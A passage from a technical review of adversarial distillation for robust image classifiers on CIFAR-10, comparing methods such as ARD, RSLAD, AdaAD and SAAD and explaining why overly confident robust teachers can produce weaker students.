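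Network size still matters. On the same 100 million pictures, the WideResNet-70-16 is 7.6 points ahead of the small network. Lee and Chung's counts of pictures that a ResNet-18 keeps getting wrong also suggest that size matters. Bartoldson and colleagues found that their small networks underfit large sets of good pictures, failing to make full use of them, so they left runs with fewer than 100 million parameters and more than 10 million good pictures out of the fit. At 10 million pictures of the best quality, their formula gives about 60% for a WideResNet with as many parameters as a ResNet-18, and 63% for a WideResNet-34-10. With more pictures, the small network probably falls further behind.

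A small compute budget is less of an obstacle than the record runs suggest. The WideResNet-28-10 that reached 63.35% trained for 400 passes, only twice as many as the TRADES and AWP network that reached 56.17%. Wang and colleagues have also released their generated images, so others working on CIFAR-10 don't have to train a generator.

On a new data set, someone has to train the generator, and the gain may be small. Wang and colleagues tested a WideResNet-28-10 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Without generated pictures, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.56%. Adding a million pictures from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while using a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Most of that larger gain came from photographs outside the training set.

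## What does a fixed robust teacher add?

A robust teacher may improve a small network without enlarging it or adding pictures. In adversarial distillation, the teacher's weights stay frozen, so the target can learn from the teacher only through its responses to the training pictures. Most methods use those responses as soft labels.

### How a soft label changes training

Suppose the target gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for truck, while the teacher gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training changes the target's output scores z, and the gradient of the cross-entropy on the score for class k is

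$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k$$

where q is the target's probability and p is the label's. The KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities has the same gradient at temperature 1, because it differs from the cross-entropy only by a term that doesn't depend on the target.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's output | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gradient with the hard label (1, 0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
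| Gradient with the teacher's output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient. Training on the hard label raises the cat score and lowers the other two, the dog score more than the truck score, even though the picture looks more like a dog than a truck. Training on the soft label raises the cat score slightly, lowers the truck score slightly and leaves the dog score unchanged.

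Training on the soft label stops changing the target once its output equals the teacher's, because the gradient is then zero, whereas the hard label's gradient reaches zero only when the target gives the cat a probability of 100%.

This matters most for pictures that a small network can't learn to classify under attack. In Lee and Chung's two-class model, such a picture keeps about half its maximum influence on the weights, and the network memorises its noise. If a teacher labelled that picture 50% and 50%, the gradient at an output of zero would vanish, so training wouldn't push the network to memorise the noise. But the teacher has to give uncertain labels to the pictures the small network can't learn, and a very robust teacher may not.

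### Four ways to use the teacher

The main methods differ in which picture the teacher labels and in the attack's objective. In the table, x is the unaltered picture, x′ is the attacked one and y is the true label. S and T are the probabilities from the target and the teacher, and KL(S, T) is the divergence between them.

| Method | Training loss | Picture the teacher sees | What the attack maximises | Where true labels remain |
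|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | α τ² KL(S(x′), T(x)) + (1 − α) CE(S(x), y) | Unaltered | CE(S(x′), y) | In the attack, and in the loss if α is below 1 |
| RSLAD | α KL(S(x′), T(x)) + (1 − α) KL(S(x), T(x)) | Unaltered | KL(S(x′), T(x)) | Nowhere |
| IAD | KL(S(x′), T(x)) + γ KL(S(x′), S(x)) | Both | CE(S(x′), y) | In the attack and in the weight γ |
| AdaAD | α KL(S(x′), T(x′)) + (1 − α) KL(S(x), T(x)) | Attacked, and unaltered if α is below 1 | KL(S(x′), T(x′)) | Nowhere |

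ARD, the method in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, resembles plain adversarial training, except that the weight updates use the teacher's answer on the unaltered picture instead of the true label. The paper used a temperature τ of 30 on CIFAR-10, though 1 worked nearly as well.

By default α is 1, which removes the true label from ARD's training loss. Lowering α to 0.9 gives a small weight to the true labels of unaltered pictures. With a MobileNet-V2 target, this raised clean accuracy from 82.63% to 86.58% but cut robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 50.42% to 41.16%.

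*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced RSLAD, which removes the true label from the attack too. The attack searches for the change that moves the target's answer furthest from the teacher's. If the teacher gives a picture 60% cat and 30% dog, the attack pushes the target away from that whole set of probabilities, rather than simply making "cat" unlikely.

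To see which change mattered, the researchers swapped the parts one at a time on a ResNet-18. ARD, trained for as long as RSLAD, had 49.70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Using only RSLAD's attack raised this to 50.35%, using only its training loss raised it to 49.94%, and using both raised it to 51.49%. The ARD paper had tried an attack on the KL divergence and found that it lowered clean accuracy without adding robustness, so the benefit of this attack seems to depend on the rest of the loss.

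IAD, or introspective adversarial distillation, responds to the finding that a teacher becomes less accurate on the target's attacks during training. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* adds a second source of labels, the target's own output on the unaltered picture. In the simpler version, shown in the table, the weight of this term is

$$\gamma = 1 - T_y(x')^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

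where T_y(x′) is the probability the teacher gives the correct class on the attacked picture. If that probability is 90%, γ is about 0.01. If it is 1%, γ is still only 0.37. The teacher's own term keeps its full weight of 1 throughout, so the target relies on the teacher more than the paper's talk of partial trust suggests. A variant that did reduce the teacher's weight had higher clean accuracy but was less robust. The target's own labels also play no part for the first 60 passes through CIFAR-10, because an untrained target has nothing useful to add.

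AdaAD trains the target to match the teacher's answer on the attacked picture. Suppose the teacher's probability for cat is 60% on the unaltered picture and 45% on the attacked one. ARD and RSLAD train the target to give 60% on both, while AdaAD trains it to give 45% on the attacked one. Huang and colleagues argue that a fixed label forces the target to be too smooth, which lowers clean accuracy, whereas a robust teacher's answer changes a little from point to point.

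AdaAD's attack searches for a picture on which the networks disagree, so the picture doesn't have to fool the target. This lets the trainer search much further from the original. When Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255, AdaAD's robust accuracy on a ResNet-18 rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, measured with the usual test budget. With the same change, the robust accuracy of every other method they tried fell below 40%. For those methods, the picture may have changed so much that the fixed label was no longer reasonable.

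Zi and colleagues had already tried a loss and attack with the same formulas as AdaAD's, keeping a term for the unaltered picture. A ResNet-18 trained this way scored 49.83% under AutoAttack, 1.7 points less than with RSLAD, and its clean accuracy fell to 79.04%. AdaAD's results may differ because it passes gradients through the teacher during the attack, which Zi and colleagues may not have done, or because the teacher and training settings were different. Either way, it isn't settled that the teacher should label the attacked picture.

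### Two teachers, or matching slopes

A single robust teacher also passes on its weaknesses, including the loss of clean accuracy that came with becoming robust. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, therefore use two teachers in their method, MTARD. An ordinary network labels the unaltered pictures and a robust one labels the attacked pictures. The attack still maximises the cross-entropy with the true label.

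The two teachers can train the target toward different outputs, and an ordinary network is usually far more confident than a robust one. MTARD balances them by adjusting their temperatures until their outputs have the same *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. For example, an ordinary teacher's output of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.11, and a robust teacher's output of 60%, 30% and 10% has an entropy of 0.90. Raising the ordinary teacher's temperature to about 3.6 changes its output to roughly 64%, 18% and 18%, which also has an entropy of about 0.90. MTARD also adjusts the weights of the two loss terms during training so that the target doesn't learn much faster from one teacher than from the other.

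*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* gives a reason to doubt this division of labour. It found that robust networks are less confident than ordinary ones, even on unaltered pictures, and that their outputs change less under attack. A student that copies an ordinary network on one picture and a robust network on a nearly identical one therefore has to learn a sharp change between the two, which robust training tries to avoid. Balancing the entropies makes the two labels similar in confidence, but they may still favour different wrong classes.

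*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim) introduces another approach, IGDM, which trains the target to match both the teacher's outputs and how those outputs change with the input. Two networks might both give a picture a 60% probability of being a cat, but a small change to the picture could lower this to 55% in one and 35% in the other. IGDM compares how sensitive each network is to such changes indirectly, using the differences between its outputs at nearby inputs. Researchers can add IGDM to other distillation methods.

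### Gains at the same target size

The early comparisons with single-model training date from 2019 to 2023. In the ARD paper, a MobileNet-V2 trained alone on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training had 80.50% clean accuracy and 46.90% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. With TRADES instead, it had 83.59% and 44.79%. With a WideResNet-34-10 as its teacher, it reached 82.63% and 50.42%. Its lead in robust accuracy over plain adversarial training was about as large under 1,000 steps of PGD, but the paper has no AutoAttack results.

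Zi and colleagues did use it, again with a WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher. The table shows each method's results on CIFAR-10 at its best point in training.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNet-V2, clean | MobileNet-V2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.38% | 45.83% | 82.48% | 46.32% |
| TRADES | 81.93% | 49.23% | 80.57% | 47.17% |
| ARD | 83.93% | 49.19% | 83.20% | 48.34% |
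| IAD | 83.24% | 49.10% | 81.91% | 48.40% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 83.40% | 50.17% |

All three distillation methods do much better than plain adversarial training. Compared with TRADES, ARD and IAD raise the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by one to two points but do not improve its robustness. RSLAD improves both clean and robust accuracy on both networks. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher was a much larger WideResNet-70-16, a ResNet-18 reached 57.74% clean and 26.70% robust accuracy with RSLAD, compared with 55.23% and 23.94% with TRADES.

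However, RSLAD used 300 passes through the data, compared with 100 for TRADES. When Zi and colleagues gave TRADES 300 passes, its best robust accuracy on the ResNet-18 was 49.50%, which reduced RSLAD's lead to two points. These comparisons exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

RSLAD's lead over TRADES grows again if both networks train to the end. After 300 passes, TRADES finishes at 47.59% and RSLAD at 51.32%, almost as high as its best point. Plain adversarial training falls to 40.99% over the same period. RSLAD therefore ends ten points ahead of plain training, but much of that gap comes from robust overfitting.

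RSLAD's gain also varies between research groups. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each method, using a different WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher. Under AutoAttack, TRADES reached 49.21%, ARD 48.62% and RSLAD 48.45%, so both older distillation methods did slightly worse than a network without a teacher. They trained RSLAD for only 200 passes and dropped the term for unaltered pictures, which may have handicapped it. They write that distillation methods are substantially ahead of single-model training, but on robust accuracy their table supports this only for the newer methods.

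AdaAD did better in this comparison, but its advantage over TRADES was mostly in clean accuracy. With AdaAD, the ResNet-18 reached 86.75% clean and 50.06% robust accuracy, compared with 83.00% and 49.21% for TRADES. Combining AdaAD with IAD gave 87.08% and 50.74%. The difference of about one point in robust accuracy could be chance, but the gain of about four points in clean accuracy is too large to ignore.

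A more recent result makes the robust gain look smaller. Huang and colleagues' best ResNet-18 scored 1.75 points above the 52.48% they cite as the best RobustBench result for this design without extra data. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* (2025) measured 52.43% for AdaAD, about the same as that RobustBench result. Huang and colleagues used the larger training budget of 32/255, and the later run may not have, which could explain part of the difference.

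### Knowledge from a larger network, or softer labels?

The distillation papers usually attribute the gain to knowledge passing from a large network to a small one. Soft labels also mean that the target is no longer trained to be completely certain on every attacked picture, which might help regardless of what the teacher has learned. Evenly softened labels should work about as well as a teacher's if softness alone is enough, and a teacher of the target's own size should add nothing if the teacher has to be larger.

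*Label smoothing* softens every label by the same rule, for instance by giving every cat picture 90% cat and sharing the other 10% equally among the wrong classes. Zi and colleagues kept RSLAD's procedure for a ResNet-18 and changed only the source of the labels:

| Source of the soft labels | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best point | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
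| Ordinary network | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Robust network | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Smoothed labels beat plain adversarial training by two points at the best checkpoint, so softening the labels seems to help a little. But they didn't match TRADES or prevent robust overfitting. The robust teacher's labels did better on both counts, which suggests that it matters which wrong classes get the remaining probability, and on which images.

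The ordinary network's labels are a less clean test because they differ in two ways at once. They are specific to each picture, but also nearly as confident as hard labels. They left the target three points less robust than plain adversarial training. The ARD paper found a similar drop with a MobileNet-V2, which reached 44.61% under PGD with an ordinary ResNet-18 teacher and 46.90% without a teacher. Cui and colleagues' frozen ordinary helpers raised robustness under PGD on CIFAR-100, but that experiment used a larger target and matched output scores instead of probabilities.

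The difference between robust and ordinary labels shows more clearly when the target trains without attacks. The ARD paper used an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with 44.46% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, to label only unaltered pictures. A MobileNet-V2 trained on these labels had 38.21% accuracy under the same attack, although it had never trained on an attacked picture. With an ordinary ResNet-18 as the teacher, its accuracy was 0.0%. The robust network's labels must therefore carry some information about which features survive an attack. However, this transfer is unreliable. With an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher, the MobileNet-V2 had only 5.46% accuracy.

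So robust labels contain something that smoothing lacks. That still doesn't show that the teacher has to be large.

### Teachers no larger than the target

*Self-distillation* with a separate teacher means training a network, freezing it, and then using it to teach a new target network of the same design. A gain therefore can't come from the teacher being a larger network with more capacity.

Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 target from a ResNet-18 teacher that had learned with TRADES. The teacher had 49.23% robust accuracy, and the target reached 50.75%. With the WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher, the target reached 51.49%, so a teacher of the same size gives about two thirds of the robust gain. The target's clean accuracy was 81.14% with the same-size teacher, slightly less than that teacher's own, but 83.38% with the larger teacher.

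Huang and colleagues' tables show a similar pattern when one puts them side by side. All the targets here are ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean, ResNet-18 teacher | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 teacher | Clean, WideResNet-34-10 teacher | AutoAttack, WideResNet-34-10 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 80.66% | 46.61% | 84.04% | 48.62% |
| IAD | 81.32% | 48.20% | 83.19% | 48.82% |
| RSLAD | 81.92% | 49.06% | 83.60% | 48.45% |
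| AdaAD | 83.13% | 49.61% | 86.75% | 50.06% |

Trained alone with plain adversarial training, the network had 82.95% clean accuracy and 47.69% robust accuracy. Replacing the smaller teacher with the larger one raised clean accuracy by 1.7 to 3.6 points, depending on the method. Robust accuracy rose by two points with ARD, changed by about half a point with IAD and AdaAD, and fell slightly with RSLAD. In these experiments, the larger teacher improved clean accuracy more reliably than robust accuracy. The two teachers were also trained differently, so size may not explain the whole gain.

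Self-distillation doesn't always help. In the ARD paper, it raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under PGD from 44.46% to 51.21%, but that network's first training run had probably gone badly, since the much smaller MobileNet-V2 started higher, at 46.90%. Self-distillation improved the MobileNet-V2 by only one point, to 47.95%. In Huang and colleagues' table, ARD with a ResNet-18 teacher is a point worse than plain adversarial training.

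The IAD paper gives a fuller test, since all its teachers share the target's design. With a ResNet-18 teacher that scored 46.70% under AutoAttack after plain adversarial training, the target reached 48.05% with ARD and 48.66% with IAD. With a TRADES teacher that scored 49.47%, the gains were only 0.5 and 0.7 points, respectively. IAD also raised a WideResNet-34-10 from 50.37% to 52.11%. The large network gained about as much as the small one, so small size can't be the only problem that a teacher solves.

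The same paper reran a method from *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening*, by Tianlong Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They used distillation chiefly to prevent robust overfitting, with two teachers that shared the target's architecture, one robust and one ordinary. The rerun gave the true label a quarter of the weight, the robust teacher half and the ordinary teacher a quarter. With a robust teacher from plain adversarial training, the ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.70% to 48.08%. With a TRADES teacher, the target reached 48.52%, almost a point below that teacher, but its clean accuracy was two points higher than the teacher's.

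These results fit Zi and colleagues' view that TRADES is a kind of self-distillation that uses the network's own output on the unaltered picture as the soft label. A network trained with TRADES may therefore gain less from a second round of soft labels.

### Soft labels without a separate teacher

ADR, the method of *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification*, dispenses with the first training run by taking its soft labels from the running average of the network's own weights. Each label mixes the averaged copy's output with the true label:

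$$p = \lambda\, P_{\text{avg}}(x) + (1-\lambda)\, y$$

On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training as the averaged copy becomes more accurate, while the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2. ADR lowers λ for a picture when the copy gives a wrong class the highest probability. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the copy assigns a picture of a cat 30% cat, 60% dog and 10% truck. Dog is ahead of cat by 0.3, so λ falls to 0.5, and the final label is 65% cat, 30% dog and 5% truck. The correct class always has the highest probability in the final label, but the label still reflects the picture's resemblance to a dog.

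With these labels, a ResNet-18 reached 50.38% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best point, compared with 48.81% with hard labels. At the end of training, it had 47.18%, compared with 43.19%, so the soft labels reduced overfitting but did not eliminate it. Adding them to TRADES raised the best accuracy from 50.10% to 51.02%. These gains in best accuracy, 0.9 to 1.6 points, are about the same as those from the same-size teachers, but without using knowledge from another network.

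The ADR paper also varied the temperature and the mixing weight, and included uniform label smoothing as the limit of a very high temperature. Robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 50.4% across all the settings, so the choice of soft label changed it by about two points at most.

Some of ADR's benefit overlaps with that of weight averaging, which alone raised the ResNet-18 from 48.81% to 49.93%. Adding the soft labels brought it to 50.85%. When AWP was also used, the soft labels raised the result from 50.72% to 51.18%. On a WideResNet-34-10 that already used weight averaging, the soft labels added only 0.1 points. Huang and colleagues offer a possible reason for the overlap. They found that AdaAD keeps the loss stable under small changes to the network's weights, while plain adversarial training makes it more sensitive as training goes on. AWP trains for this kind of stability directly, so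 a network that uses it may gain less from soft labels.

The ResNet-18 with all three additions had 83.26% clean and 51.18% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 83.38% and 51.49% that Zi and colleagues reached with RSLAD by distilling from a WideResNet-34-10. However, the two papers used different training settings. Plain adversarial training was three points more robust in the ADR paper, so RSLAD might well have scored higher with that paper's settings.

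## Why can a more robust teacher produce a weaker target?

Many of the teachers in those experiments were only moderately robust. The WideResNet-34-10 that Zi and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 scored 53.08% under AutoAttack, while the best networks on RobustBench now score above 70%. But Zi and colleagues had already found in 2021 that a stronger teacher doesn't always help more. Their targets became more robust as the teacher grew to moderately larger than the target, then less robust as it grew further. Researchers call this *robust saturation* and usually attribute it to a capacity gap, meaning that a small network can't reproduce the answers of a much larger one.

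### Fifteen teachers for one small network

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, an earlier paper by Lee and Chung, who also counted the unlearnable pictures, tests this explanation and introduces a method, SAAD. They used each of 15 robust networks from RobustBench to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six distillation methods: ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD, AdaAD combined with IGDM, and AKD, a 2022 method that adapts the teacher's signal to its confidence. A ResNet-18 trained without a teacher, using TRADES, scored 46.46% under AutoAttack.

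For five of the 15 teachers, the targets' average across the six methods was below that baseline. The table shows these five in bold, along with four of the others. Each teacher is named after the research group that trained it, except LTD, which is named after a training method.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Targets' average | Range over six methods | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
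| **Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16** | 73.71% | 43.17% | 41.73–44.75% | 20% |
| **Wang, WideResNet-70-16** | 70.69% | 46.40% | 44.53–48.66% | 37% |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.20% | 47.75–52.28% | 68% |
| **Gowal, WideResNet-28-10** | 63.38% | 42.05% | 40.85–44.26% | 15% |
| **Dai, WideResNet-28-10** | 61.55% | 41.81% | 40.52–43.92% | 22% |
| Gowal, ResNet-18 type | 58.50% | 46.72% | 43.62–50.46% | 42% |
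| LTD, WideResNet-34-20 | 57.71% | 50.34% | 48.67–52.55% | 93% |
| LTD, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 51.87% | 50.55–53.45% | 98% |
| **Sehwag, ResNet-18** | 55.54% | 45.37% | 42.28–49.69% | 37% |

Of the 15 teachers, the most robust is among the worst, and the best is the second least robust. The correlation between a teacher's robust accuracy and its targets' average is about −0.3, which is too weak to help in choosing a teacher.

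Size doesn't explain the pattern either. Sehwag's network has the same design as the target, yet the targets it taught averaged ten points less than it did. Rebuffi's is 24 times as large as the target and helped with every method. Four of the 15 teachers are WideResNet-28-10s, and their targets average from 41.81% to 48.50%. A capacity gap may still matter, but it can't be the main reason some teachers fail.

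"Weaker" here means weaker than TRADES. The lowest of the 90 results is 40.52%, about the same as the 40.85% the network reached with plain adversarial training. So even the worst teachers left the target roughly where ordinary hard labels would have.

The baseline matters too. Zi and colleagues measured 49.23% for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, almost three points more. Only three of the 15 teachers produced targets with a higher average, although the training settings differed.

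### Confident teachers and examples that transfer

In the SAAD paper, Lee and Chung compared two teachers that failed, Bartoldson's and Gowal's WideResNets, with two that worked, Rebuffi's network and the smaller LTD one. They altered training pictures to fool the target, then ran the teachers on the altered pictures. On most of them, the failing teachers gave nearly all the probability to the correct class. The successful teachers spread the probability more widely, so their outputs had higher entropy.

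The teachers' labels were mostly correct even when their entropy was high. On the 20% of attacked pictures with the highest entropy, the two teachers tested each classified over 94% correctly.

A nearly certain soft label is almost a hard label, and hard labels lead to robust overfitting. When RSLAD used Bartoldson's teacher, robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell 5.4 points from its peak. It fell 7.0 points with Gowal's teacher, and 0.2 points or less with Rebuffi's and LTD's.

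The researchers also measured how much a target depends on the particular pictures it was trained on. They trained two targets on different halves of CIFAR-10 and attacked both on the same test picture. If ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two outputs and ȳ is their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1, the *adversarial variance* is the average over test pictures of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y_2).$$

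It was 0.006 with the LTD teacher, 0.027 with Rebuffi's, 0.083 with Bartoldson's and 0.306 with Gowal's. So targets with confident teachers learned more that was specific to their own half of the data.

These four teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, so an experiment with one teacher gives better evidence. Lee and Chung mixed increasing shares of the true label into the output of Rebuffi's network, which made its labels more confident and changed nothing else about training. The variance rose steadily with the share of the true label, and targets with higher variance overfitted more.

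The paper's main explanation is that the target's adversarial examples don't transfer to a confident teacher. Its abstract describes transferable examples as those that "remain effective against the teacher", which sounds as though they must fool it. The exact definition is looser. Let δ_S be the change that the attack finds against the target and δ_T the change it finds against the teacher. An example is transferable if

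$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

An example is transferable if the teacher's output under the target's attack is closer to its output under its own attack than to its output on the unaltered picture. Suppose the teacher gives the unaltered picture 90% cat, 8% dog and 2% truck, and gives 50%, 40% and 10% under its own attack. If the target's attack produces 60%, 32% and 8%, the divergence is 0.31 from the unaltered output and 0.02 from the output under the teacher's own attack, so the example is transferable even though the teacher still answers "cat". If the target's attack produces 88%, 10% and 2%, the divergences are 0.003 and 0.33, so the example isn't transferable.

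Across the 15 teachers, the share of transferable examples correlates with the targets' average robust accuracy at about 0.94. But the share depends on the target as well as the teacher. Switching from RSLAD to SAAD raised it from 20% to 33% with the same Bartoldson teacher. The share is therefore partly a result of training, so someone choosing a teacher can't know it in advance.

Another experiment shows that the other examples contributed little to robustness. After 90 passes on all the data with Bartoldson's teacher, 4,839 of the 50,000 training pictures gave transferable examples. Continuing training on only those pictures gave 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.05% for the remaining 45,161 and 44.42% for the full set. Clean accuracy with the small set was 80.70%, more than three points below the other two runs, so discarding nine tenths of the pictures isn't a good remedy.

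### Two ways to use a confident teacher

SAAD keeps all the pictures and gives each a weight in the distillation loss. Checking the definition for every picture would require a separate attack on the teacher, so the method uses the entropy of the teacher's output under the target's attack instead:

$$w_i = H\big(T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big)$$

With ten classes, if the teacher assigns 99% probability to the correct class and spreads the rest evenly, its output has an entropy of 0.08. An output of 60%, 30% and 10% has an entropy of 0.90, so a picture with that output gets about eleven times as much weight.

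The mathematical link between entropy and transferability is loose. Lee and Chung derive a lower bound on how transferable an example is, but it includes the logarithm of the smallest probability in the teacher's output under its own attack. If that probability is one in a million, the bound is below −11 whatever the entropy, which is too low to be useful. They acknowledge this and treat the weight as a rule of thumb. Computing the entropy from the unaltered picture instead of the attacked one lowered robust accuracy from about 50.3% to about 48%.

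SAAD builds on AdaAD with IGDM. With Gowal's WideResNet as the teacher, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.76% to 50.35%. But SAAD also uses weight averaging, and the older method in that comparison did not. With weight averaging, the older method reached 48.18%, so SAAD's weighting accounts for about two of the 5.6 points. SAAD's clean accuracy was also 2.4 points lower, at 83.69%. A variant called SAAD-C also trains the target to match the teacher on unaltered pictures, mainly those for which the teacher is confident under attack. It reached 86.39% clean and 49.72% robust accuracy, a gain of 1.5 points in robustness over the older method with weight averaging, with no loss of clean accuracy.

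Changing the teacher helps more than SAAD's weighting. With the smaller LTD network, AdaAD and IGDM reached 53.45% without any weighting, three points more than SAAD reached with either confident teacher. With the larger LTD network, SAAD scored 52.69% and the older method 52.55%, so the weighting adds almost nothing when the teacher is suitable. It is mainly useful when the teacher can't be changed, or when nobody knows yet whether the teacher is a good one.

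An earlier remedy, from 2024, changes the measure of agreement. Yin, Xiao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment*, trained ResNet-18 targets with five teachers that scored between 51.72% and 59.64% under AutoAttack. They too found that the targets didn't improve with the teacher's robustness. In their view, the KL divergence is to blame because it makes the target copy the teacher's exact probabilities. Their *slack matching* asks only for the same order of classes, measured by the Spearman rank correlation:

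$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of classes and dᵢ is the difference between the ranks that the teacher and the target give class i. Ranks jump when two classes swap places, which leaves no useful gradient. Training therefore replaces the jump with a smooth curve.

Suppose a teacher assigns three classes probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, and the target assigns them 50%, 30% and 20%. The order is the same, so the correlation is already perfect, but the KL divergence is 0.56, and minimizing it would push the target towards 97%. Slack matching thus stops pushing the target to be certain, a pressure that the SAAD paper later identified as harmful. It also removes useful information, because a teacher that is 97% sure and one that is 40% sure teach the same thing if they rank the classes in the same order. With ten classes, swapping the two least likely is penalized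 as much as swapping the top two.

Yin and colleagues combine slack matching with a term that makes the target rely on the same regions of the picture as the teacher. They report that the combined method outperformed earlier ones. The attack still uses the KL divergence, so exact probabilities still affect which pictures the target trains on.

### What the teacher's confidence does to the gradient

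In their 2026 paper, Lee and Chung give a theoretical reason why confidence should hurt. They use the same two-layer network that memorises the noise in a few unlearnable examples, and add a teacher. The network's *margin* m is its output multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the answer is right and zero when the network is undecided. If m_T is the teacher's margin on the unaltered example and m the target's on the attacked one, the loss is

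$$L = \sigma(m_T)\,\ell(m) + \sigma(-m_T)\,\ell(-m), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

σ(m_T) is the probability the teacher gives the correct class, so the loss is the cross-entropy with the teacher's soft label. As with any soft label, the gradient is the target's probability minus the label's:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - \sigma(m_T).$$

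The target can't detect the feature that identifies an unlearnable example, so its margin on that example starts near zero. The table gives the gradient at this starting margin and at a margin of 3, which the target reaches by memorising noise. A negative gradient means that training increases the margin.

| Source of the label | Target's margin 0 | Target's margin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −0.50 | −0.05 |
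| Teacher with margin 5 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Teacher with margin 1 | −0.23 | +0.22 |
| Undecided teacher, margin 0 | 0 | +0.45 |

A teacher with a margin of 5 assigns the correct class a probability of 99.3%, so training on its output gives almost the same gradient as training on the hard label. If the target has already begun to memorise noise, the gradient from an undecided teacher counteracts the memorisation.

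The theorem covers two kinds of teacher. Both are confident on learnable examples, so the target learns the robust feature with high probability. If the teacher is undecided on the unlearnable examples, the target does as well on new learnable examples as it would if there were no unlearnable ones. If the teacher is confident on them too, the target memorises noise and fails under attack, just as it does without a teacher. This second teacher is confident because it recognises a feature that the target can't represent, and it is no less robust than the first.

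The guarantee for the undecided teacher doesn't last forever, but it lasts longer than memorisation takes in the other case. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the ratio of the two times is

$$\frac{1}{mP\,(\sigma_0\sigma_n\sqrt d)^3}$$

where m is now the number of filters, P the number of patches, d the length of each patch, σₙ the standard deviation of the noise and σ₀ that of the starting weights. With the values in Lee and Chung's simulation (80 filters, 4 patches, a length of 100, and standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.01), the ratio is about 49.

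The theorem predicts that a very confident teacher should have the same effect as hard labels, and the measurements in the SAAD paper fit this closely. With Gowal's WideResNet as the teacher, ARD, IAD, RSLAD and AKD gave a ResNet-18 between 40.57% and 40.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.85% from plain adversarial training. For a MobileNet-V2, the four methods gave 41.47% to 41.78%, compared with 41.54% from plain adversarial training.

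The proof relies on the same assumptions as the model without a teacher, most importantly that the target cannot detect one feature. It also covers only two extremes, a teacher with a margin of exactly zero and one whose margin grows with the dimension. The zero-margin teacher is uncertain because it cannot detect that feature either, but real teachers can be uncertain for other reasons. LTD stands for low temperature distillation, so some of those two networks' uncertainty probably comes from having been trained on soft labels themselves.

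### Two teachers, five methods

Lee and Chung then compared a low-entropy and a high-entropy teacher on CIFAR-10. The teachers' average entropies on unlearnable pictures were 0.059 and 1.882, out of a maximum of 2.303. The last two columns show how far robust accuracy fell between its best point and the end of training.

| Method | AutoAttack, low-entropy teacher | AutoAttack, high-entropy teacher | Late fall, low-entropy | Late fall, high-entropy |
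|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 8.04 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 7.42 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 8.03 | 0.50 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% | 5.06 | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% | 7.23 | 0.53 |

Changing the teacher moved the average by ten points, while the best and worst methods with the same teacher were only four to six points apart. Comparisons between distillation methods therefore mean little unless the methods use the same teacher.

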